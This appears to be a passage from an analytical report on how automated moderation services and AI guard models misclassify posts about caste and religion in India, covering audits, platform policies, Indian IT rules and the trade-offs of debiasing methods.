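For Muslims, the audit used a version of AUC in which half the sentences are about Muslims and the rest come from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.86, OpenAI 0.85, Amazon 0.75, Microsoft 0.61 and Google 0.50, which is chance level.

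The researchers also ran swap tests, in which "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36. Amazon had the strongest bias against words for Muslims and Jews, but that bias disappeared when the sentences were hateful. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The tests always compared Muslims with Christians, so they don't show how the services would treat Muslims compared with Hindus, which is the more important comparison in India.

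To find out what kinds of harmless text caused trouble, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They used a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. These were some of the types they found, as shares of each service's false positives:

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
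| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful event or topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counter-speech, which criticises hatred | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how likely each service was to flag such posts. Google made many more false positives than Perspective, so 9% of Google's errors represents far more counter-speech. But all five services made mistakes of the first three types. "I am a Dalit from Agra" belongs to the first type, a news report about an attack on a Dalit wedding to the second, and a Dalit's reply to a casteist insult to the third.

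The audit covered eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim. To repeat the tests with caste names, an auditor would have to collect new sentences, because the names would make little sense in most of the existing ones.

### Stories about people who aren't Christian

Moderation services also check text that AI systems write, such as stories and film scripts. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested whether these services block harmless text about some groups more than others. In a July 2025 version, they tested Perspective, services from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta's guard model, Llama Guard. They used seven datasets, including two they created from material about films and television shows.

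For services that return a yes-or-no flag, they defined speech suppression as a ratio:

speech suppression = false positive rate for text about the group ÷ false positive rate for the whole dataset

A ratio of 1 means that the service flags harmless text about the group as often as harmless text in general. If it flags 9% of harmless texts about non-Christians and 6% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.5.

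This ratio can understate the gap between two groups because the whole dataset includes the group itself. If half the harmless texts in the example concern non-Christians, the service must be flagging only 3% of the others:

overall rate = (9% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 6%

The service therefore flags harmless texts about non-Christians three times as often as other harmless texts, although the ratio is 1.5. The ratio also doesn't show how often the service flags harmless texts. It would still be 1.5 if the rates were 0.09% and 0.06%, which would matter much less to a writer.

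Proebsting and colleagues compared nine groups, including Christians and non-Christians. Text about every group except Christians and straight people was more likely to be wrongly flagged than other text, with some variation between services. Wrongly flagged text about non-Christians was more likely to be flagged for violence or hate, while wrongly flagged text about disability was more likely to be flagged for self-harm or health.

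This result includes a guard model, so it is some evidence that the bias against minority religions in older classifiers carried over to newer systems. But "non-Christian" is too broad a category for India, where it covers almost everyone. It groups Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains together, along with Jews and Muslims in the West. A service that wrongly flagged many stories about Muslims and very few about Hindus could get the same result as one that did the opposite.

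The services did better on the material designed for testing AI-written text than on traditional datasets of users' posts. This may be partly because longer texts give a system more context, but the datasets also differ in topic and labelling. The study measured only false positives, so a service that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore can't show whether any of the services would catch a casteist insult in a film script.

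### Three guard models and mentions of South Asia

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published rates for Southern Asia as a region. They collected English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found mentions of nationalities by searching for words such as "Indian" and looking up the birthplaces of the people named. They then tested seven systems.

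Four were filters that developers use to remove unwanted text before they train a language model. Hatebase is a list of slurs and Shutterstock a list of sexual words, while Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers. The other three were guard models of about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged for Southern Asia and, for comparison, for two other regions:

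| System | Type | Southern Asia | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | Word list | 1.8% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | Word list | 43.4% | 46.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | Classifier | 45.2% | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Classifier | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 25.8% | 6.5% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 23.1% | 26.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 32.1% | 37.9% | 98.7% |

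Llama Guard flagged sentences about Southern Asia four times as often as those about Western Europe. However, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard flagged sentences about Southern Asia slightly less often than those about Western Europe, so the three guard models don't share a bias against South Asians. Llama Guard's rate for Southern Asia was also close to its average of about 26% for other regions, which suggests that Western Europe was the exception. Among the filters, Dolma stands out because it flagged sentences about Southern Asia more often than those about any of the other nine regions in the analysis.

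These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They also ran the guard models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. There, the number of "unsafe" verdicts ranged from 3,921 to 10,800, depending on the model:

lowest rate = 3,921 ÷ 257,210 = 1.5%

highest rate = 10,800 ÷ 257,210 = 4.2%

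This selection also affects comparisons between regions. Nearly all the Central American sentences contained a word from the Shutterstock list, so many were probably sexual, and a guard model might flag those for good reason. The sentences about Southern Asia had a different mix of content. A swap test that changes only the nationality, for example from "Indian" to "French", would isolate its effect.

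The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filter rates for a region would add up to at least 100%, but for Southern Asia they add up to 91.3%. Either some sentences entered the sample another way, or the rates contain an error.

The sample for Southern Asia may also be small, since the seven percentages are consistent with as few as 221 sentences. At that size, the 95% interval for Llama Guard's 25.8% would run from about 20% to 32%. The researchers found a statistically significant difference from other regions for only one of the seven systems.

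Two undergraduate linguistics students interning with the research team labelled 500 sentences by hand. They would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged and 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that the systems remove too much, and many of the flags do look unnecessary. But the 91.3% isn't a false positive rate for a social media platform, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and asked the students whether to remove the text from training data. For example, the sentences to keep included an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it could make sex workers less visible, but a platform could reasonably remove it.

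The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. The models may disagree partly because they are designed to detect different things. On the sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property. Some of its flags on sentences about South Asians may therefore be unrelated to hatred.

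Stranisci and colleagues did not test caste or religion, though they leave religion to future work. The regional result can't stand in for either, because the United Nations' definition of Southern Asia extends from Iran to Bangladesh and a sentence about "an Indian lawyer" doesn't indicate the lawyer's caste.

### A guard model trained for Indian languages

IndicGuard is meant to fix one obvious weakness of other guard models, which are trained mostly on English data. Its training data includes about 25,000 examples in each of Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. The examples cover general harms, "culture-adaptive" harms involving matters such as religion and caste, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

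Nearly all this text is translated. The team ran an existing safety dataset through Google Translate, with the general examples and jailbreaks in English and the cultural ones in Hindi. This trains the model in ten languages, but it doesn't add the insults that people use in each of them. Translating a Hindi example into Tamil won't produce the abuse that a Paraiyar in Tamil Nadu receives. Translation also won't reproduce all the ways people spell Hindi in Roman letters, which Perspective handled badly in the Hindi tests. Bramhecha and colleagues don't report how many examples concern caste or how many of those are harmless.

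In the one cultural example they print, a user asks in Marathi for help with an essay supporting British rule in India, and the dataset labels the request unsafe, as hatred of an identity. Many Indians would find the essay offensive, but it is a historical argument that a teacher might well set as an exercise. A model trained on many such labels could learn to treat unpopular political arguments as hate speech, and then flag ordinary posts for or against reservation.

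The finished model had a mean F1 of 0.88 on users' messages, averaged over the ten languages and English. Results varied with the kind of harm:

| Test examples | F1 for users' messages | F1 for chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| General harms | 0.867 | 0.869 |
| Culture-adaptive harms | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| All three | 0.880 | 0.885 |

The gap between English and the Indian languages was only about 0.01, which is less impressive than it sounds because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples and the team translated both the same way. On Konkani, which was not in the training data, the F1 for users' messages fell to 0.75.

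The paper concludes that both the cultural examples and the jailbreaks improved the model. The summary offered as evidence uses the figures in the table above, but those figures describe one finished model on different test examples, so they don't show what improved it. The overall score rises when jailbreaks are included because jailbreaks are easier for the model.

A better comparison uses separate models that the team trained on increasing amounts of data. Averaging the published results for the 11 languages gives:

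| Training data | F1 for users' messages | F1 for chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| General harms only | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| General and cultural harms | 0.854 | 0.832 |
| General harms, cultural harms and jailbreaks | 0.846 | 0.834 |

Scores for users' messages fell slightly in every language after the team added the cultural examples. The team may have used harder test examples for the later models, in which case the declines don't mean the models got worse. But these figures don't show that the cultural examples helped, and a developer who wants a model to recognise casteism shouldn't assume that a translated cultural dataset will be enough.

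IndicGuard outperformed CultureGuard, a 2025 multilingual guard model whose developers adapted safety examples to different cultures. On users' messages in all the languages combined, IndicGuard's F1 was 0.881 and CultureGuard's was 0.819. But IndicGuard had the advantage of training on translations from the same source as the test. The comparison also has no separate result for caste, so IndicGuard's higher score could come entirely from general harms and jailbreaks.

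### Does IndicGuard really flag nothing harmless?

Other published results contradict the claim that IndicGuard wrongly flagged 0.00% of the harmless questions in XSTest. If correct, that figure would be a large improvement on the commercial services.

XSTest has 250 harmless questions and 200 unsafe ones. The team reports that IndicGuard passed all the harmless ones and caught 58.57% of the unsafe ones, which would be about 117. Its overall accuracy should then have been:

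(250 + 117) ÷ 450 = 82%

The reported accuracy is 58.67%. That figure, and the reported share of all questions that the model flagged, make sense only if the team counted a single question as harmless and the other 449 as unsafe:

unsafe questions caught = 263 ÷ 449 = 58.57%

overall accuracy = (263 + 1) ÷ 450 = 58.67%

share of all questions flagged = 263 ÷ 450 = 58.44%

All three match the published figures exactly. The 0.00% therefore appears to rest on one question. And if the team used the standard 450 questions, the model must have flagged many harmless ones, because it flagged 263 and only 200 are unsafe:

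harmless questions flagged, at least = 263 − 200 = 63

false positive rate, at least = 63 ÷ 250 = 25%

Even a genuine score of zero on XSTest would reveal little about how a model handles caste. The test's ten types of harmless question include double meanings, figures of speech, historical events and privacy. None of the types concerns caste or reservation, and none of the examples that Röttger and colleagues print mentions either. The closest type consists of absurd questions about real groups, such as why gay people can't travel through time. All the questions are in English, so they can't test the languages the team built IndicGuard for.

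Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on their test doesn't show that a model is strong in general. If a model passed all 250 harmless questions, its true error rate on similar questions would probably be no more than about 1.5%. That limit would not apply to "I got my seat through the SC quota", which is unlike any of the 250 questions.

The IndicGuard team has released the model and its training data. A developer could count how often caste names appear in the harmless training examples, then run the 400 reservation sentences through the model in English and Hindi.

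## What happens on the platforms themselves?

People outside a social media company can almost never calculate how often its classifiers make mistakes on posts about each caste. They would need a sample of both the posts the company removed and the posts it kept, and usually only the company still has the removed ones. But outsiders can read the company's rules, look up how many posts it reports removing, collect abusive posts that it left up, and interview users about their complaints.

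In 2021, Kain and colleagues read the transparency reports of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube and found that none listed casteist hate speech separately from other kinds. Facebook's reporting form let users specify that a post denigrated a caste, so the company could probably have counted at least those complaints.

Separate figures for each caste could also mislead. Suppose a platform published the number of posts it restored after appeals, and every appeal against a wrongful removal succeeded. (These figures are invented.)

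| | Posts naming Dalits | Posts naming Brahmins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of authors who appeal | 10% | 40% |
| Posts restored | 100 | 200 |

People who expect a platform to ignore them have little reason to appeal. Most of the 12 anti-caste scholars and activists interviewed in 2021 expected to be ignored when they reported abuse, and many never checked what the platform had decided. If mistakes are counted from appeals, a platform could therefore appear to make twice as many mistakes on posts about Brahmins when it really makes half as many.

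### When did caste enter the rules?

A hate speech policy usually lists protected characteristics, such as race and religion, and forbids attacks on people because of them. Kain and colleagues used change logs and archived web pages to work out when three large platforms added caste:

| Platform | Started operating in India | Caste in the hate speech policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2006 | 31 August 2018 | 12 years |
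| YouTube | 2008 | By 14 November 2019 | Up to 11 years |
| Twitter (now X) | 2013 | 12 January 2020 | 6 or 7 years |

YouTube's date comes from the earliest archived copy of its policy page, so the company may have added caste sooner. Twitter's date is more precise, because an archived copy from three days earlier doesn't mention caste. Twitter's delay is also longer than it looks, because Indians were using the site years before the company set up an Indian business.

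These dates could still affect classifiers, because a classifier trained on moderators' past decisions reflects the rules in force at the time. A moderator who left a casteist post up in 2017 may have applied Facebook's policy correctly, but a classifier trained on that decision would learn that the post was acceptable. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check whether this happened.

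Adding caste to the main list didn't extend every rule to it. Twitter banned repeated slurs against protected groups in October 2018, but that part of the policy left out caste until December 2020. In December 2019, Facebook published a list of comparisons it considered dehumanising. It added casteist comparisons in 2020, removed them a few weeks or months later without explanation, and restored them on 28 January 2021. The 2021 study dates the removal to 12 October in its text but to 12 November in its timeline, so the comparisons were missing for either 15 weeks or 11.

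By August 2021, Facebook classed comparisons of Dalits to menial labourers as its most serious kind of hate speech. The rule addresses a common form of abuse. Several of the interviewees had been told to go back where they came from, which they understood to mean the work traditionally assigned to their caste. But campaigners against that work use the same vocabulary. A classifier that learned to associate "Dalits" and "sewers" with abuse would flag both "Dalits belong in the sewers" and a campaigner's "The city still sends Dalits into the sewers" (both examples are invented).

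According to Equality Labs' *Caste, Race, and Religious Hate Speech On Bluesky*, Facebook's and Twitter's policies still included caste in 2025, as did TikTok's. YouTube's policy listed caste when Kain and colleagues last checked, in August 2021. The guidelines of Bluesky, a newer rival to X, prohibited promoting hatred based on race, gender, religion, ethnicity, nationality, disability or sexual orientation, but did not mention caste. Moderators could perhaps treat an attack on Dalits as an attack on an ethnic group, but the guidelines left that to their judgement.

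### Reporting a casteist post

Even where platforms had rules, users had trouble applying them because the reporting forms often didn't match. In 2021, Twitter's policy covered caste, but its form still showed an older list of protected groups that omitted caste. YouTube's form had an option for hateful content but no list of groups, and Instagram's option was similarly general. Clubhouse, an app for live audio conversations, didn't mention caste in its guidelines but let users report a room's title as casteist. It had no equivalent option for what people said inside the room, and nobody could replay the conversation afterwards.

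If a reporting form has no option for caste, users may report a casteist insult as general harassment, and the company may never count it as casteism. If developers also use reports to find training examples, they will find fewer posts labelled as casteist than users reported.

The people Kain and colleagues interviewed said caste abuse was harder to report than race or gender abuse, and that platforms hardly ever acted on their reports, though Twitter sometimes did. One interviewee with a large following got a post removed by phoning Twitter's policy director after the normal process had failed. The same person said Twitter listened to people with a blue tick, which then marked a verified account, and called this "a hierarchy in itself".

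Some people avoided reporting abuse because they feared the complaint would be used against them. The interviewees compared this to Dalits who go to the police and find themselves accused. The study also reproduces a tweet urging people to mass-report an anti-caste activist's account to silence him. Such a campaign could work if a platform removes posts automatically after enough reports, or treats the number of reports as evidence of abuse. A classifier trained on those reports could then learn to label his posts as abusive.

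The interviewees were prominent people who spoke openly about caste, so they probably attract more abuse than most Dalits and have better contacts at the companies. The Centre for Internet and Society, which published the study, disclosed that it receives research grants from Facebook India, though the findings are unfavourable to Facebook.

### What can collected posts show?

Campaigners have tried to test enforcement more directly by collecting hateful posts. The best-known study of this kind for India is Equality Labs' 2019 study of 1,000 hateful Facebook posts. It recorded slurs, abuse over reservation, and attacks on anti-caste leaders and inter-caste relationships. Kain and colleagues cite it as evidence that Facebook sometimes removed explicit hate speech and later restored it.

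A few documented cases are enough to prove that a platform makes a particular kind of mistake. They aren't enough to estimate how often, even if researchers report every post they find and record which ones stay up. Suppose users write 1,000 casteist posts in a week and a classifier removes 700 of them within minutes. Researchers find 100 of the remaining 300 and report them. A month later, the platform has removed 10 of those 100 and none of the 200 that nobody reported. (All these figures are invented.)

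share of reported posts still up = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%

share of all casteist posts still up = (300 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 29%

Both percentages are correct. The first measures how the platform responds to reports about posts its classifier missed. The second measures the share of abuse that stays up, which researchers can't calculate without knowing about the 700 posts removed before they began looking.

Researchers who search for well-known slurs could make the opposite error and conclude that a platform removes most casteist abuse when it removes only the obvious part. Their searches will miss coded posts and find ones that a classifier is relatively likely to recognise. Neither kind of sample can be used to measure false positives, because neither contains harmless posts.

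The 2025 report on Bluesky collects examples but does not measure how common hateful content is. It links to 18 posts or profiles, from 13 accounts, that Equality Labs considered hateful. Two of the accounts supplied seven of the 18. Thirteen of the 18 attack Islam or Muslims, and most of the rest use ethnic slurs for South Asians or Bangladeshis. Only one contains a caste slur, "Chandala", an old name for a group treated as untouchable.

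One of the 18 posts had been deleted by the time the report came out. The report doesn't say who deleted it or whether anyone had reported the others, so a removal rate can't be calculated from these figures. The examples are evidence that such posts existed on Bluesky, which is mainly what the organisation wanted to show when it asked the company to protect caste explicitly.

One of the attacks on Muslims illustrates a problem with using these posts as training data. It accuses a Muslim man of creating a false Hindu profile on a matrimonial site and raping a Dalit girl, and presents this as part of a conspiracy. The caste group it names is that of the alleged victim. A developer who labelled the post "hateful" without recording the target could teach a classifier to associate "Dalit" with hatred of Muslims.

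Equality Labs also found that some Bluesky users had compiled lists of Dalits to block, a form of exclusion that no classifier test would detect. Bluesky lets users subscribe to filters and blocklists that other people have made, and the report includes another user's warning about one such list. A Dalit on a popular list could lose part of her audience even if Bluesky's own systems judged all her posts correctly. She can use the same tools to block abusive accounts and phrases, but she then has to do some of the moderation herself.

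### Did one word take down a government post?

In August 2026, Indian officials accused Meta, which owns Facebook, of letting AI remove posts because of single words. The dispute began with a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. On 23 July, during student protests over leaked exam papers, he promised young people strict action against the leaks. Facebook later briefly restricted the post.

Meta told The New Indian Express that it had removed the video in error and restored it, according to the newspaper's *'Far from settled'* (2026). Unnamed sources told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that Meta had blamed a glitch in its automated content filters. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said publicly that he didn't fully accept the company's account of a technical error, according to ANI's *MeitY Summons Meta Over PM Modi's Post Removal* (2026).

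Users saw a notice that the video was unavailable in their region after a legal request, as Singh (2026) reported in *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi’s Facebook post*. A platform would normally show such a notice when it carries out a government or court order, not when an abuse classifier flags a post. Meta may have mishandled an order about something else, or its filter may have wrongly matched the video to material covered by such an order. Either would fit the "operational error" that Meta cited in Reuters' *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi’s post* (2026). The report also includes an on-record apology from Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs. None of this establishes that a classifier misread what Modi said.

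The claim about single words came later and has weaker support. Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reported that ministry officials met Kaplan and other executives between 5 and 10 August. According to unnamed sources, the officials said Meta's AI had learned to detect only "static" keywords on all three of its platforms. They asked the company not to take down posts based on AI decisions alone.

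One unnamed official gave the example of a Facebook post in which a government organisation announced that law enforcement agencies had secured the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives. Khalistan is the independent Sikh state that some separatists want to create. The official said that Facebook's system removed the post automatically because of the word "pro-Khalistan", without taking the context into account, and that a human reviewer would have prevented the mistake.

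Neither Meta nor the ministry had answered Business Standard's questions by the time it published. Kaplan's apology doesn't confirm the claim either, because it concerned only the Modi post. The example therefore rests on one official's account. Business Standard doesn't name the organisation that wrote the post or quote its wording, so outsiders can't look for the post or test the wording.

The mistake is plausible because all five commercial services in the 2024 audit wrongly flagged some descriptions of hateful events, and an announcement about extradited separatists is a similar kind of text. The official's explanation is harder to judge because a fugitive's name, a photograph or a phrase about terrorism could have triggered Facebook's system. Meta could check by running the post through the same system with "pro-Khalistan" removed, and then with only the names removed.

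The claim that the system detects only keywords is probably too simple, because large platforms have used neural networks for years, and these take in more than individual words. But a neural network can still behave much like a keyword filter, as Jigsaw's early classifier did with "gay". The effect on the person whose post is removed is much the same in both cases, but the fix is different. A developer can delete a word from a blocklist in a minute, while correcting a learned association requires new training examples.

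Another official told the newspaper that X also restricts posts containing barred keywords without human review. The ministry was studying cases on several platforms and might act on the results. A published study of that kind could be the first official evidence on this question in India. It would be more useful if it included posts by ordinary people and recorded whether the keywords were names of castes, religions or political movements.

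The officials' examples so far are posts by the prime minister and a government body. According to ANI, the ministry also wanted Meta to ring-fence verified accounts, which presumably means giving them extra protection from mistaken removal. That might have protected both posts, but it would not help an unverified Dalit user whose post about her own caste triggers the same filter. It would also formalise the hierarchy the interviewee described on Twitter.

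A human reviewer would help her only if the reviewer understood the post. The interviewees believed that platforms' Indian staff and moderators tended to come from upper castes and often failed to recognise casteism, but they had no staffing figures to prove it. The fact-checker who saw nothing hostile in *ke naam par* was an experienced Indian professional, so adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a casteist insult. A reviewer is more likely to correct an obvious false positive, such as a flagged family story that contains the word "Chamar".

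### What does Indian law require?

Indian law requires moderation software to be reviewed, but this requirement probably doesn't cover most abuse classifiers. The Information Technology Rules of 2021 ask large platforms to use technology to identify certain types of content "on a best-effort basis", in the words of PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The Centre for Internet and Society notes that the Rules also call for human oversight and periodic review of the tools. A 2018 draft would have made automated filtering mandatory, but the final version says only that platforms "shall endeavour" to use it.

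As issued in 2021, Rule 4(4) requires platforms to consider accuracy, fairness and the tools' tendency towards bias and discrimination in this review. That wording could easily cover caste, but the review applies to tools used under the same rule, which concerns depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and copies of material that the platform has already removed under a legal order. A classifier that a company runs to enforce its own hate speech policy seems to be outside the review. The rule also doesn't require companies to publish the findings.

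Large platforms must publish periodic compliance reports under Rule 4(1)(d), which the Centre for Internet and Society analysed when the Rules came out. These reports cover complaints and the amount of material removed, but not how many removals were mistakes. A company could comply fully and still give the public no way to compare error rates between posts about Dalits and posts about Brahmins.

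Other legal changes give companies more reason to automate. In 2026, the government gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a valid government or court notice (Pandey, 2026, *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline*). The new limit took effect on 20 February (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*). A platform that misses it can lose its safe harbour, the protection in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act against liability for what users post.

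Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that short deadlines leave little time for human review and may lead platforms to remove lawful satire and political comment automatically. The three-hour limit has a narrower direct effect than this suggests, because it starts only when a notice identifies the content, and three hours is enough time for a person to read one post. The indirect effect may be larger, since a company that fears receiving many notices can reduce their number by removing doubtful posts before anyone complains.

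The incentive can be expressed as a threshold. If a classifier's score is an accurate probability that a post is unlawful, a company that wants to minimise its costs should remove any post that scores above:

threshold = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of wrongly leaving a post up)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly leaving a post up costs nine times as much, because the company could lose its legal protection, it falls to:

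threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10

Suppose "Keep the SC quota in medical colleges" scores 0.18. The company would leave it up at the first threshold and remove it at the second, lower one. The lower threshold would also remove the sneer about the quotawala surgeon if it had the same score, so stricter liability could protect some Dalits from abuse but also lead companies to remove more of what Dalits write. The balance might shift further if the government makes platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, a change it was considering in November, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026).

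The government was therefore pressing Meta both to keep posts up and to take them down. While it objected to the removal of Modi's video, police in Hyderabad had registered a case against the head of Meta India over Facebook videos that allegedly depicted Modi abusively, according to Reuters. A company in that position has good reason to take special care with posts by and about the prime minister, but much less reason to worry about wrongly removing a post by an unknown Dalit student.

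Government orders also make it harder to study classifiers from outside, because a post can disappear for reasons unrelated to its classifier score. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which the government can issue on specified grounds, from notices under Section 79, which concern unlawful content more generally. An auditor who finds that many posts about a caste protest have vanished might blame a biased classifier when the platform was obeying an order.

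A ministry advisory in December 2026 could make some of these cases easier to tell apart. It calls on platforms to give affected users the government's takedown notice and tell them the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). It doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A. In August, the ministry was considering a rule that would make its advisories compulsory, an official said in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). But the advisory concerns only government notices, so it gives users no new right to an explanation when a classifier removes their posts.

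## Can the disparity be reduced, and at what cost?

Developers can make a classifier treat group names more equally, but the methods that do this best usually make it miss more abuse. Published tests of these methods mostly cover religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. None appears to measure whether a method reduces an abuse classifier's errors on caste names, so the evidence for caste is indirect.

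### Hiding the names

The simplest remedy is masking, in which a program replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier scores the post. "My sister is a Dalit lawyer" and "My sister is a Brahmin lawyer" both become "My sister is a [GROUP] lawyer", so they must get the same score.

That score can still be too high. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They compared masking with adding swapped copies of comments to the training data, and with a penalty for scoring swapped versions differently. The table shows how each version scored the harmless sentence "Some people are gay" and the same sentence with four other groups:

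| Version of the classifier | Gay | Straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the masked classifier flagged the sentence about Muslims, which the original classifier had passed. The placeholder replaced every listed term, so the classifier came to associate it with the abuse that surrounded any of them, and the placeholder alone scored 0.54. "Christian" was not on the list, so it was not masked. Because nobody has a complete list of castes, an Indian list could also leave some caste names unmasked.

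Masking also hides casteist abuse. For example, it turns "A Pallar will never be a Vellalar", an invented sentence that resembles one of the Tamil hate speech examples, into "A [GROUP] will never be a [GROUP]". The insult depends on which caste is which, and masking removes that information from the classifier's input.

Some developers instead replace the term with a broader word, such as "color" for "black". Garg, Masud and colleagues warn in their survey that this can cause "bias shift", in which the new word picks up the old word's association with abuse. Replacing "Chamar" with "caste" could therefore bias a classifier against every post that mentions caste.

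### Why removing the words didn't remove the bias

Ghosh and colleagues retrained their own classifier in three ways, using 120 of the suspect words their automated search had found. For masking, they replaced these words in the training comments with an unknown-word marker. For deletion, they removed every training comment that contained one. For balancing, they trained the original classifier further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word.

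| Method | BPSN AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Masking | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Deletion | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Balancing | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Masking and deletion reduced the classifier's performance and made it slightly more biased. The researchers think the bias came from DistilBERT, the underlying pretrained language model. DistilBERT had already learned about words like "muslim" from general text, and the test comments still contained them.

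Deleting every training comment that contains "muslim" may not stop a classifier from associating the word with abuse. A pretrained model represents words that people use in similar ways with similar numbers. If the classifier learns from the remaining comments that words about terrorism or immigration signal abuse, it can associate "muslim" with abuse to some extent. Deletion also removes harmless comments that might have corrected the association. Deleting every comment that contains "Chamar" could have the same problem, because "Dalit", "SC" and the usual insults would still be in the data.

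The pretrained model may explain only part of the remaining bias. The bias measures used real comments, and those about Muslims may mention violence more often than others do. A swap test on the retrained classifiers would show how much of the remaining bias came from the names themselves.

Balancing has better scores in the table, but most of its gain was on words other than group names. The BPSN AUC rose by 0.11, from 0.71, for the cluster of strong insults such as "bastards", but by only 0.01, from 0.90, for the cluster that contained "muslim", "hindu" and "christian".

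### Adding examples and changing their weight

Adding harmless examples to the training data keeps the name visible and gives the classifier evidence that people use it innocently. Dixon and colleagues tested this remedy at Jigsaw, and it cut the total difference in false positive rates by 29%. Garg, Masud and colleagues note that it did not make the false negative rates more uneven, though the test sentences were artificial.

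For caste, the main effort is finding harmless comments to add to the training data. In the invented training set where 60% of comments with "Dalit" were abusive, the developers needed about 1,000 more harmless ones. A hundred jatis with the same imbalance would need about 100,000. These comments should also resemble what people post, because an encyclopedia article about a caste won't teach a classifier much about Hindi typed in Roman letters.

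Developers who can't find enough comments can generate them. Reichert and colleagues wrote template comments, used a neural network to paraphrase them, and built a training set in which half the comments were toxic and half mentioned an identity. The results for their most complex model, a network that reads words in sequence, were:

| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, comments mentioning an identity | 4% | 24% |
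| False positives, other comments | 2% | 20% |
| False negatives, comments mentioning an identity | 8% | 3% |
| False negatives, other comments | 3% | 1% |

Before rebalancing, false positives were twice as common for comments that mentioned an identity as for those that didn't. Afterwards they were only 1.2 times as common, which is fairer by that measure, but there were six times as many false positives. False positives also increased in the simpler models, but by less.

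The new mix of training data probably explains much of this. Only 8% of the original comments were toxic, so a model trained on half-toxic data expects far too much abuse. The operator can correct for this by changing the threshold:

real odds of abuse = 0.08 ÷ 0.92 = 0.087

odds in the rebalanced data = 1

score equivalent to a real probability of 0.5 = (1 ÷ 0.087) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 0.087) = 0.92

An operator who kept the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag comments with only about an 8% chance of being abusive.

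Another option is to give comments about rarely mentioned groups more weight in training, without changing the comments themselves. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested this on 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The BPSN AUC for Muslims rose from 0.82 to 0.91, so harmless comments about them were less likely to score as more toxic than real abuse. But the BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough data to measure it, which indicates that the model missed more abuse. For Christians, it fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

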